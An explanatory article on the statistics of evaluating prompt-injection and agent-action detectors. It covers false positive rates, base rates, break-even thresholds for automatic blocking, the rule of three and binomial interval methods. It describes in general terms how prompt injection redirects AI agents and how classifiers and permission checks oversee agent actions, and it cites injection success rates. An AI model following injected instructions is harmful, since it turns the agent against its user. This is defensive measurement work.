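# How many examples are needed before a detector's false positive rate can justify automatic blocking

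## What a detector's error rates measure

In computer security, a detector is a program that classifies inputs or actions as malicious or benign. Spam filters and network intrusion detection systems are old examples. Many newer detectors screen the traffic of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing instructions, known as tool calls, to read a file, send an email, query a database or run a command. These newer detectors usually target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or a calendar entry, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

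Every detector misses some attacks and flags some harmless cases. These false positives matter little while a person checks each flag, but they matter a great deal under automatic blocking, where the system stops any input or action the detector flags without human review. An operator considering automatic blocking needs to know how often the detector flags harmless cases, and the usual evidence is a test on examples already known to be harmless or attacks. How many examples the test needs is mostly a question of statistics, though the answer also depends on how much harm mistakes do and where the examples came from.

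### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which a prompt is flagged. According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Prompt injection detection*, its filter scores prompts from 1 to 99, with low scores for likely attacks. A rule that blocks every prompt scoring below 50 stops more attacks than a rule that blocks below 20, but it also stops more legitimate prompts. Many other detectors score from 0 to 1, with high scores for attacks. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff for PromptGuard, Meta's injection detector. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of benign inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 on the same model reduced those rates to 12.8% and 1.0%.

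A detector's score only ranks cases, so a high score does not mean that an attack is likely. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the text that tools return to agents, and one of them, PIGuard, gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had changed. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks cases from how well it decides what to allow or block once someone fixes a threshold. It points out that a detector with acceptable overall metrics may still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable. Blocking depends on these decisions, so the relevant error rates are those at the threshold the operator will use.

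With the threshold fixed, each case ends in one of four ways.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign case** | false positive | true negative |
| **Malicious case** | true positive | false negative (a missed attack) |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by the number of benign cases, so adding more attacks to a test set does not change how precisely the FPR is measured. The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the number of true positives divided by the number of malicious cases. Neither rate is very informative without the other, since a detector that never flags anything has an FPR of zero. The base rate is the number of malicious cases divided by the number of all cases, and it describes the traffic rather than the detector.

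An example is benign if it lacks what the detector is meant to detect. Jacob and colleagues count a query as benign if it contains no prompt injection, even if it is toxic or otherwise breaks the provider's rules. Testers who counted flags on these toxic or rule-breaking queries as correct would get a different FPR from the same outputs.

The labels must also come from a source other than the detector. A system's logs show what share of traffic it blocked, but that share includes both wrongful blocks and caught attacks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence framework for agents, says that the allow and block rates from its own monitoring help engineers find cases to investigate, but that measuring an FPR requires examples with known labels or independent adjudication.

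### The share of flags that are wrong

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of benign cases flagged divided by the number of all benign cases. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which divides the same number by all flags. The two can differ greatly when attacks are rare.

In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this through for a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Suppose its detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of 0.1%. About 100 benign events a day then raise an alarm, along with the two intrusions, and 98% of the alarms are false. The FPR has to fall to 1 in 100,000 before two alarms in three are right. Detection matters much less: at that same FPR, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the share of correct alarms only from 66% to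 58%. In general, with base rate b and detection rate D,

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − b) × FPR / [(1 − b) × FPR + b × D].

Two meanings of "false alarm rate" are easy to confuse. Axelsson defines it as the share of benign events that trigger an alarm, but elsewhere in the same article writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, which is the share of alarms that are false.

A test set cannot directly show what share of a detector's flags will be wrong in live traffic, because its builders choose how many attacks to include. In the version of BIPIA, a public injection benchmark, that Liu uses for the main results, 2,435 of 3,635 examples contain an injection, a much larger share than in ordinary traffic. The FPR and the detection rate do not depend on this mix, so an operator can measure them on a test set and combine them with the base rate of live traffic to estimate the share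 of wrong flags. Both rates depend, however, on the kinds of benign and malicious cases in the set. In Liu's comparison, the detector ProtectAI v2 flags 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of the benign tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. For intrusion detection, NIST (2003), the US standards institute, describes the false alarm measurement as one made in a given environment during a particular time frame.

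### What a flag sets in motion

A detector's verdict has no effect until the operator attaches an action to it. The system can log the case and let it through, attach a warning, ask a human, or block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent combines several of these actions. One classifier scans what tools return and adds a warning to the agent's context when the content looks like a prompt injection. Another checks the agent's riskier actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

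Blocking requires the most evidence because no later step can correct a mistake before it takes effect. A false positive in a log takes up some of an analyst's time. The agent can disregard a mistaken warning, and a person asked to approve a benign action can say yes. This human check is weak, since Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention as the prompts accumulate, but the benign action usually goes ahead. Under automatic blocking, every false positive becomes a wrongful block, which stops a benign case and burdens someone who did nothing wrong.

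The harm from a false positive depends on what follows the block. In Liu's setting, the deployment responds to a flag by dropping the tool's output or by halting the task and asking a human, and Liu counts the task as lost either way. In Claude Code, the agent receives the denial with a reason and usually finds another route, so Anthropic counts a false positive as a single retry. Two operators could therefore run detectors with identical error rates and reasonably make opposite decisions about automatic blocking. Each needs a tolerable rate, p*, which is the FPR at which the harm from wrongful blocks equals the harm that blocking prevents.

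Cloudflare advises operators to begin with logging, review the flagged prompts, adjust the threshold, and change the action to block "once confident". Its documentation doesn't give the number of examples an operator needs to be confident.

### Per call, per task, per session

A detector's FPR also depends on whether it is counted per prompt, tool call, session or user, even on the same data. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents, counts by trajectory, the full sequence of steps in one run. A safe run is a false positive if any step triggers an intervention. Liu reports the FPR both per tool output and per task for AgentDojo.

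| Detector | Benign tool outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |

If a detector flags each of k benign cases in a session independently with probability p, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Liu's 97 tasks contain 339 outputs, or about 3.5 per task. With that average as k, the formula gives 3.1% for Wolf Defender, which matches the measured rate, and about 71% for both PIGuard and ProtectAI v2. The measured rate for ProtectAI v2 is close to 71%, but PIGuard's is well below it, as would be expected if PIGuard's flags cluster in the same tasks.

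The gap is much wider in long sessions. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% per tool call for its full pipeline. At that rate, a session with 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, again assuming independent errors. Anthropic says this rate would be a serious usability problem on long tasks if every false positive ended the session.

Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem, and asked how much data a detector must examine before anyone can say that it has missed an attack. In his own calculation, he treated ten log records as one event. An FPR of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day over his 100,000 daily events, but ten a day if the detector judges each of the million underlying records separately. An operator therefore has to state the test result, the daily traffic and the harm from a mistake in the same unit before comparing them.

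### A measured rate is an estimate

A test set is a sample. In the traffic that the detector will face, some share p of benign cases would draw a flag. That share is the true FPR, and nobody knows it. The simplest model treats each benign test example as an independent draw from this traffic, with probability p of a flag. The number of flags X among n examples then follows the binomial distribution:

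P(X = x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n examples draw a flag. The measured rate X/n is an estimate of p, and a fresh test set would usually give a somewhat different one.

How far a measured false positive rate is likely to fall from the true rate depends on n, the number of legitimate actions tested. *Parallax* (2026), which tests a layered set of checks on agents' actions, reports a 0% false positive rate because the default configuration blocked 0 of 50 legitimate actions. If the true rate were 2% and many teams each ran a test of 50 legitimate actions on the same system, about 36% of them would measure a rate of 0% by chance, 37% would measure 2%, 19% would measure 4%, and 8% would measure 6% or more. The reported count of zero is correct, but it does little to distinguish a true rate of 2% from a much lower one.

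A confidence interval turns such a count into a range of values for p. The stricter configuration in *Parallax* blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, or 36%, and the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method gives a two-sided 95% interval of 23% to 51%. The 95% means that if researchers computed such intervals in many studies, and every assumption held in each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that this is not a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 23% and 51%, because the true rate is either in that range or outside it. Researchers would need a further assumption about which rates were plausible before the test to assign a probability to one particular interval.

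Greenland and colleagues calculate that, for two normally distributed estimates of equal precision, the second falls inside the first one's 95% confidence interval only 83% of the time, so the interval is not a forecast of the next test's result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

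Blocking requires the FPR to be below some maximum but not above any minimum, so the suitable figure is a one-sided 95% upper bound. The exact binomial method sets this bound so that it falls below the true FPR in at most 5% of valid tests. Two-sided intervals are still useful for describing how precisely a test has measured a rate.

Both kinds of limit account only for random variation in which examples are sampled. Greenland and colleagues observe that assumptions such as random sampling are easy to state but hard to satisfy. Twenty near-copies of one prompt are not twenty independent examples, and the interval does not widen if the 50 actions in a test differ from what agents do in practice.

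### Zero flags in 200 calls

Suppose a company has a detector that judges each tool call its AI agents make before the call runs. The company tests the detector on 200 benign calls and 50 malicious ones. It flags none of the benign calls and 40 of the malicious ones, so its measured false positive rate is 0% and its measured detection rate is 80%.

In live use, the agents make 100,000 benign calls a day, and attackers make one attempt a day, consisting of a single malicious call. One in five test examples was malicious, compared with about one in 100,000 live calls. A wrongful block costs the company $8, and a successful attack costs it $1,000.

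The detector flagged none of the 200 benign calls in the test. If its true false positive rate is zero, automatic blocking would stop about four in five attacks and no benign calls. If the rate is 0.1%, it would also stop about 100 benign calls every day. A test of 200 calls could easily come out clean in either case, so this result isn't enough to decide whether the company should let the detector block calls automatically.

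## How low the false positive rate must be for blocking to pay

Security researchers broadly agree that a detector needs a low FPR, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field has no clear understanding of what "low" means. An operator can calculate how low the FPR must be for automatic blocking, based on the traffic and the stakes.

### The break-even rate

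Suppose a share b of all calls are attacks, and the detector catches a share D of them. If each blocked attack averts harm worth V, blocking saves b × D × V per call on average. The detector also wrongly blocks a share (1 − b) × FPR of all calls, and each wrongful block costs C. The saving exceeds the cost when the FPR is below the tolerable rate,

p* = [b / (1 − b)] × D × V / C.

In the running example, attackers make one malicious call a day for every 100,000 benign ones, so b / (1 − b) is 1 in 100,000. The detector caught 80% of attacks in the test, though that figure is uncertain because the test included only 50 attacks. If it catches the same share in live use, blocking averts an average of 0.8 attacks a day, which saves $800. At $8 each, 100 wrongful blocks a day would cancel that saving, so p* is 100 / 100,000, or 0.1%.

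At an FPR of exactly 0.1%, the company is no better off than it would be without the detector. At 0.05%, it gains $400 a day. The most it can gain at this detection rate is $800 a day, but an FPR of 1% would leave it $7,200 a day worse off.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, derive the same condition from a decision tree. After each verdict, the operator compares the expected cost of acting with that of doing nothing. Acting on an alarm has the lower expected cost when the FPR is below p*. The tree also shows when the operator should disregard the detector. For one detector, with a missed intrusion costing 500 times as much as a false alarm, they find that the operator should ignore every alarm if fewer than about 7 in 100 million sessions are intrusions, and treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.71% are.

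They apply this formula to a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which 43 of a day's 660,000 simulated network sessions were intrusion attempts. Their detector's best setting had an FPR of 0.015% and a detection rate of 72%. For that setting, the formula gives a break-even FPR, p*, of about 2.3%, more than 100 times the actual FPR. The FPR at a detector's best setting can therefore be far below p*, which marks only the point where blocking stops being better than doing nothing.

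### Why most blocks can be wrong

At an FPR of 0.1%, the company's detector blocks 100 benign calls for every 0.8 attacks, so only about 1 block in 126 stops an attack. People who expect nearly every block to be correct because the detector is accurate are neglecting how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone with a positive result has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson concludes that operators should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect. The formula for p* includes this comparison through b.

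Axelsson's requirement of about 1 false alarm per 100,000 events is 100 times stricter than the company's p*, although the traffic is similar. His is stricter because his alarms go to a security officer, and he cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships which suggests that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. An automatic block needs nobody's attention, so the company can accept 125 wrongful blocks for each attack stopped, provided each wrongful block does little enough harm. But if blocked users can appeal to a member of staff, that person has the same problem as Axelsson's officer, because honest appeals will far outnumber dishonest ones.

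An operator can also start from the number of false alarms it will accept. *Statistical Problems with Statistical-based Intrusion Detection* (Heberlein, 2007) shows that if an organisation accepts r false alarms for each real attack reported, the FPR can be at most about b × D × r. This matches the formula for p* when r equals V/C, which is 125 in the running example. At break-even, the share of blocks that stop an attack is therefore C / (C + V), whatever the base rate and detection rate. The same fraction follows from the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) of choosing the verdict with the lowest expected cost. Under that rule, the operator blocks a call when the chance that it is an attack is above C / (C + V), or about 0.8% here.

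In Heberlein's example, a department has 200 workstations, each producing 5 million log records a day, and suffers about four new kinds of attack a year. Even if the department accepts 999 false alarms for each real one, a detector that catches 85% of these attacks needs an FPR below about 9 in a billion, which Heberlein considers unrealistic.

Much of this strictness comes from counting every log record as an event. Heberlein also compares two detectors with the same detection rate. One classifies whole program runs with an FPR of 0.1%, and the other classifies individual system calls, of which there are 200 per run, with an FPR of 0.001%. The second detector's FPR is 100 times lower, but its base rate is 200 times lower, so its alarms are correct only half as often.

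### Large stakes and budgets for wrongful blocks

If a successful attack costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, p* rises to 10%. At that rate, the company would wrongly block 10,000 calls a day at a cost of $80,000, which equals the expected harm that blocking prevents. But a session with 200 benign calls would have 20 wrongful blocks on average. Agents would rarely finish their work, users would leave, and each block would cost more than $8. The formula assumes that the cost per wrongful block stays the same however many there are, so it sets p* too high when V is large. The company could calculate p* separately for the few kinds of call that can do $100,000 of damage, such as payments, and apply a stricter limit to the rest.

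Another safeguard is a budget, which caps the number of wrongful blocks per day, user or session. A budget of 20 a day across 100,000 benign calls limits the FPR to 0.02%. Session budgets often require a lower FPR than expected because errors accumulate across calls. At an FPR of 0.1% per call, a benign session of 200 calls has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors are independent. If all the company's traffic came in such sessions, about 91 of the 500 sessions each day would have at least one wrongful block.

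| Limit the company sets | Highest FPR per call | Wrongful blocks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even (p*) | 0.1% | 100 |
| Block in at most 5% of 200-call sessions | 0.026% | 26 |
| At most 20 blocks a day | 0.02% | 20 |
| Block in at most 1% of 200-call sessions | 0.005% | 5 |

Flags can also cluster, as PIGuard's appeared to in AgentDojo. On τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, Liu found that the detector ProtectAI v1 flagged 5.1% of benign outputs but only 6.8% of tasks. Independent errors would have affected about 11% of tasks. When flags cluster, they affect fewer sessions but recur within them. An operator with records of whole sessions should count the affected sessions directly.

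A budget is easier to set than p* because it needs no estimate of V or b, but meeting it doesn't show that blocking is worthwhile. Ulvila and Gaffney object on similar grounds to earlier proposals for a "required" or "manageable" false alarm rate, which they say don't completely measure what a detector can do. Twenty wrongful blocks a day cost the company $160, so the detector has to stop at least 16% of attacks to cover that cost. The company should therefore use the lower of the two limits.

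If benign calls increase tenfold and attacks do not, p* and the FPR allowed by a daily budget both fall to a tenth of their previous values, while the session limit stays the same. Axelsson expected logged activity to grow faster than intrusions, which would lower the required FPR over time.

### What a wrongful block costs, and who pays

A wrongful block costs less when the user or agent can recover from it. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that rephrasing can sometimes overcome a language model's mistaken refusal, whereas a detector placed in front of the model stops the input for good. In some systems, such as Anthropic's auto mode, a denied agent may try another way. Suppose a retry succeeds for nine in ten of the company's wrongly blocked calls, at a cost of 50 cents each, and the tenth still costs $8. The average cost of a wrongful block then falls to $1.25, and p* rises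 to 0.64%.

Attackers can retry too. If an attacker makes two attempts and the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it stops both only 64% of the time, and p* falls back to about 0.51%. Allowing retries helps most when they are easier for honest users than for attackers, for instance when the user has to confirm the action through a channel that the injected text can't reach.

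C also includes less visible losses. Ulvila and Gaffney count the responder's time and what users lose while the system runs at reduced performance. Heberlein adds the work that staff give up to investigate alarms, such as installing patches or closing old accounts, and warns that a detector could therefore make a site less secure.

These costs often fall on people who get little of the benefit. Suppose $2 of the $8 is the company's support cost and $6 is the user's lost time. A company that counts only its own $2 would calculate a p* of 0.4%, instead of the original 0.1% that counts everyone's losses, and accept 400 wrongful blocks a day. It would spend $800 to avert $800 of harm, while its users lost another $2,400.

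Wrongful blocks may also be concentrated in a small group of users. Shire and Kim report that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct) misclassified about a third of a set of benign, security-related prompts from public collections. They chose these prompts to provoke mistakes, so the figure doesn't estimate an ordinary FPR. But it suggests that people who write about security for a living could be wrongly blocked far more often than the average user. A per-user budget for wrongful blocks would reveal this difference, which a company-wide average would hide.

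### Blocking compared with asking

The formula compares blocking only with letting every call through, but operators usually have other options, and blocking has to be better than those too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when few users are attackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Cloudflare suggests a challenge for prompts with moderately suspicious scores, which adds friction without stopping the user outright. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives the example of a single score that triggers a block at an FPR of 0.1%, an alert at 1% and an escalation at 10%.

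Suppose the company could instead ask the user to approve each flagged call. Each answer costs $1, and users approve every benign call but refuse half of the flagged attacks. Asking prevents $400 of harm a day. Blocking would prevent another $400, but each wrongful block costs $7 more than a question. Blocking is therefore better than asking only if the FPR is below about 0.057%, a little over half the original p*. If users refused 90% of flagged attacks, the limit would be about 0.011%.

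The limit on the false positive rate therefore depends on how well people answer permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. At the testers' refusal rate, asking prevents so little harm that the limit for blocking returns to almost 0.1%.

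That comparison may underestimate how well asking the user works. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. They also saw many routine prompts, whereas a detector with an FPR of 0.1% would prompt a user about once in 1,000 benign calls. In the study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so users might refuse more dangerous commands if prompted less often. Even so, at that FPR more than 99% of prompts would concern benign calls.

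### When the inputs are guesses

One could object that nobody knows V or b. Axelsson admits that the probabilities in his calculation are subjective, and Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share their costs. Ulvila and Gaffney recommend that an organisation use industry surveys to get an initial range, then work through the consequences for its own systems.

V is especially easy to overstate because it is the harm that a block averts, and many attacks would have failed anyway. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several agents. With the permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. The running example assumes that every missed attack succeeds. If only 19.03% did, V would be about $190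 and p* about 0.019%. If only 0.09% did, V would be 90 cents and p* would be below one in a million. Neither value of V is a safe estimate, because attackers who adapted to a particular model would probably succeed more often than these fixed scenarios did. The difference still shows how much p* depends on the agent behind the detector.

The usual reply to the objection is to calculate the result over a range of values and see whether the decision changes, as medical researchers do when they evaluate diagnostic tests. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends plotting a test's net benefit over a range of reasonable exchange rates between the two kinds of error, because the right rate is subjective. With D at 80% and C at $8, the company's p* varies as follows:

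| Attacks | V = $100 | V = $1,000 | V = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten days | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One a day | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Ten a day | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The cells repeat along the diagonals because p* depends on attack frequency and V only through their product, the expected daily loss if nothing is blocked. The company therefore needs to estimate only that loss, not frequency and V separately. Blocking would pay in every cell if the detector's FPR were 0.0005% and in none if it were 20%, so a company that knew its FPR was either of these could decide despite its uncertainty about attacks.

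For rates in between, the company can calculate how large the expected loss from attacks must be for blocking to pay. With an FPR of 0.5%, it would wrongly block 500 calls a day at a cost of $4,000, so the expected loss would have to exceed $5,000 a day. Managers who can't put a figure on that loss may still be confident that it is well above or well below $5,000. If they aren't, testing the detector on more examples won't settle whether to block, and the company needs better evidence about attacks or a cheaper response than blocking.

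## What an observed count says about the true rate

### Zero flags and the rule of three

The company's detector flagged none of 200 benign calls. If flags are independent, a detector with a true FPR of p passes all n benign calls in a test with chance (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 200 calls, the bound is 1.49%. At that rate, automatic blocking would stop about 1,490 benign calls a day, while the company can tolerate 100. The company would lose about $11,100 a day, after accounting for the attacks that blocking prevented.

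Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading reports of operations with no complications, and recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the full formula gives 9.5%.

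The 3 comes from the 95% confidence level. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses the same kind of bound at 90% confidence to decide which inputs a simpler model can safely handle. With zero bad cases among 300, the bound is 0.76% at 90% confidence and 0.99% at 95%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so after zero flags its upper end is about 3.7/n, or 1.83% for the company's test. If software offers only two-sided intervals, the upper end of a 90% interval can serve as the one-sided 95% bound.

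### How often a clean test misleads

The same formula gives the chance that a detector with a known FPR gets through 200 benign calls without a flag.

| True FPR | Wrongful blocks a day | Chance of zero flags in 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 98% |
| 0.1% (p*) | 100 | 82% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 37% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 13% |
| 1.49% | 1,490 | 5% |

A detector exactly at the tolerable rate would produce no false positives in the company's 200-example test 82% of the time. A detector with five times that rate would still do so more than a third of the time. Accepting less confidence wouldn't make the test sufficient, because even the 50% upper bound for 0 of 200 is 0.35%, which is above the tolerable rate.

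*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this argument to red-team suites, which are sets of prompts meant to draw harmful outputs from a model. The event counted is a harmful output instead of a false positive, but the arithmetic is the same. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts has a 73% chance of producing no harmful outputs on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and a 59% chance on AdvBench's 520. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the upper bound on its true rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

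Kaur doesn't dismiss these suites, because a clean result on AdvBench can rule out common failures, though not rare ones. If the true harm rate were 1%, a model would have only a 0.5% chance of a clean result. XSTest, another suite in the review, includes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and a refusal on one of these is close to a false positive. A model that wrongly refused 0.1% of such prompts would have a 78% chance of refusing none of the 250.

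Kaur also works out when one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, comparing the hypothesis that the true rate is p with the hypothesis that it is half of p. Each result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by its likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. With 520 prompts and p at 0.1%, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.77 and a single failure multiplies them by 1.54, so the failure changes the odds by a larger factor. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.13%, and the clean result is stronger when p is higher than that.

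This comparison is easy to misread at higher rates. When p is 1%, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but both are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts. A single failure is evidence against the model only when p is below about 0.27%.

For the company's 200 calls, the point of equal weight is about 0.35%, well above its p* of 0.1%. Finding no flags in the test barely changes the odds that the FPR is 0.1% rather than 0.05%, multiplying them by 0.90. A single flag would have multiplied them by 1.81.

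### Counts above zero

When a test produces k flags, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer flags would have a 5% chance. Uddin and colleagues write the same bound as a percentile of a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The parameters are k + 1 and n − k, so in Excel the formula is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). It gives these bounds:

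| Benign examples | 0 flags | 1 flag | 2 flags | 5 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 19.9% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 2.35% | 3.11% | 5.18% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% | 1.05% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.158% | 0.210% | 0.350% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% | 0.105% |

In large tests the bound is about 4.7/n after one flag, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. If the company's detector had flagged one of the 200 calls, the bound would have risen from 1.49% to 2.35%, or up to 2,350 wrongful blocks a day.

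A measured rate below p* is therefore not enough. Five flags in 10,000 calls is a measured rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% the company can tolerate, but the upper bound on the true rate is 0.105%. Zero flags in 3,000 calls would put the bound just below 0.1%, but a company planning such a test also has to consider how likely a good detector is to produce no flags.

The ratio of the bound to the measured rate depends mainly on the number of flags. With 5 flags in a large test, the bound is about twice the measured rate. With 50 flags, it is about 27% higher than the measured rate, whether the test had 10,000 examples or a million.

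### Which interval to use

The bounds above come from the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method, which keeps every value of p that would not make the observed count too extreme. Published evaluations often use other methods, and some of these fail badly at low rates.

The textbook interval relies on a normal approximation. It takes the measured rate p̂ and adds and subtracts a multiple z of its estimated standard error:

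p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval.

If p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%. With one flag in 200, the interval runs from −0.48% to 1.48%, which includes impossible negative rates.

The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from the measured rate p̂. It includes every p that is within z standard errors of p̂. Even when the test found no flags, a candidate of 1% has a standard error above zero, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point.

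The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior for p is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2, which puts extra weight on rates near 0% and 100%. After k flags in n examples, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters k + 1/2 and n − k + 1/2, and the interval's limits are percentiles of that distribution.

| Method | One-sided 95% bound, 0 of 200 | One-sided 95% bound, 1 of 200 |
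|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 1.32% |
| Jeffreys | 0.95% | 1.94% |
| Wilson | 1.33% | 2.21% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.49% | 2.35% |

Statisticians judge these methods by their coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found that the normal interval's coverage is erratic even in large samples. For a true rate of 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 examples and 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because, with 592 examples, the interval based on exactly one flag ends just below 0.5% and so misses the true rate, and about 15% of tests produce exactly one flag.

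Many textbooks advise using the normal interval only when at least 5 or 10 events are expected. At the company's p*, it would take 5,000 benign calls to expect five flags. Brown and colleagues show that even in very large samples, a nominal 95% interval that meets the five-event condition can have coverage as low as 87.5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same problem in evaluations of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval.) They simulated thousands of small evaluations of models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, normal intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short. Resampling can't help when a test produces no flags, since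 every resample of 200 unflagged calls also has zero flags.

The drop from 95% to 92.5% is an average over success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Detectors' false positive rates are close to 0%, where the shortfall can be much larger. If the company's detector had a true FPR of 0.1%, 82% of tests with 200 calls would give an interval of exactly 0%, so the nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 18% of the time.

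For general use, Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior to Clopper–Pearson intervals. Brown and colleagues also advise against Clopper–Pearson, calling it "wastefully conservative", unless the user insists that coverage never fall below the stated level. The method is conservative because the number of flags must be a whole number, so the coverage of a 95% interval usually exceeds 95%.

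An operator who wants to justify automatic blocking has good reason not to rely on the Jeffreys upper bound when a test finds no false positives. If the company tested 2,000 benign calls and found no flags, that bound would be 0.096%, just below p*. But a detector with a true FPR of exactly 0.1% would get the same result 13.5% of the time, far more than the 5% that a 95% bound is supposed to allow. Brown and colleagues noticed this weakness near zero, and their modified Jeffreys interval uses the Clopper–Pearson limit when the count is zero. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) points out that one-sided limits are harder to approximate than two-sided ones because the distribution of measured rates is skewed.

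The exact method requires a larger test. For the company's 200 calls, the choice of method hardly matters, since every method except the normal one gives a bound at least nine times p*. It can matter in a close case, such as five flags in 10,000 calls, where the upper bound is 0.098% by Jeffreys, 0.103% by Wilson and 0.105% by Clopper–Pearson. These bounds fall on both sides of p*, so an operator who picks the method after seeing the count could get whichever result it prefers.

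### Bringing in earlier evidence

Some statisticians object to relying on upper bounds at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious 95% bound can lead to poor decisions when someone uses it in a later calculation. The company would make this mistake if it treated 1.49% as the FPR it should expect. Expected costs depend on the average of the plausible rates, weighted by their probabilities, and that average is usually much lower than the bound.

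Calculating such an average requires a prior, and priors meant to assume nothing can give different results. After 0 flags in 200 calls, the average FPR is 0.25% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.50% under a uniform prior. The company would expect about 250 wrongful blocks a day under the first prior and 500 under the second, both of which are too many.

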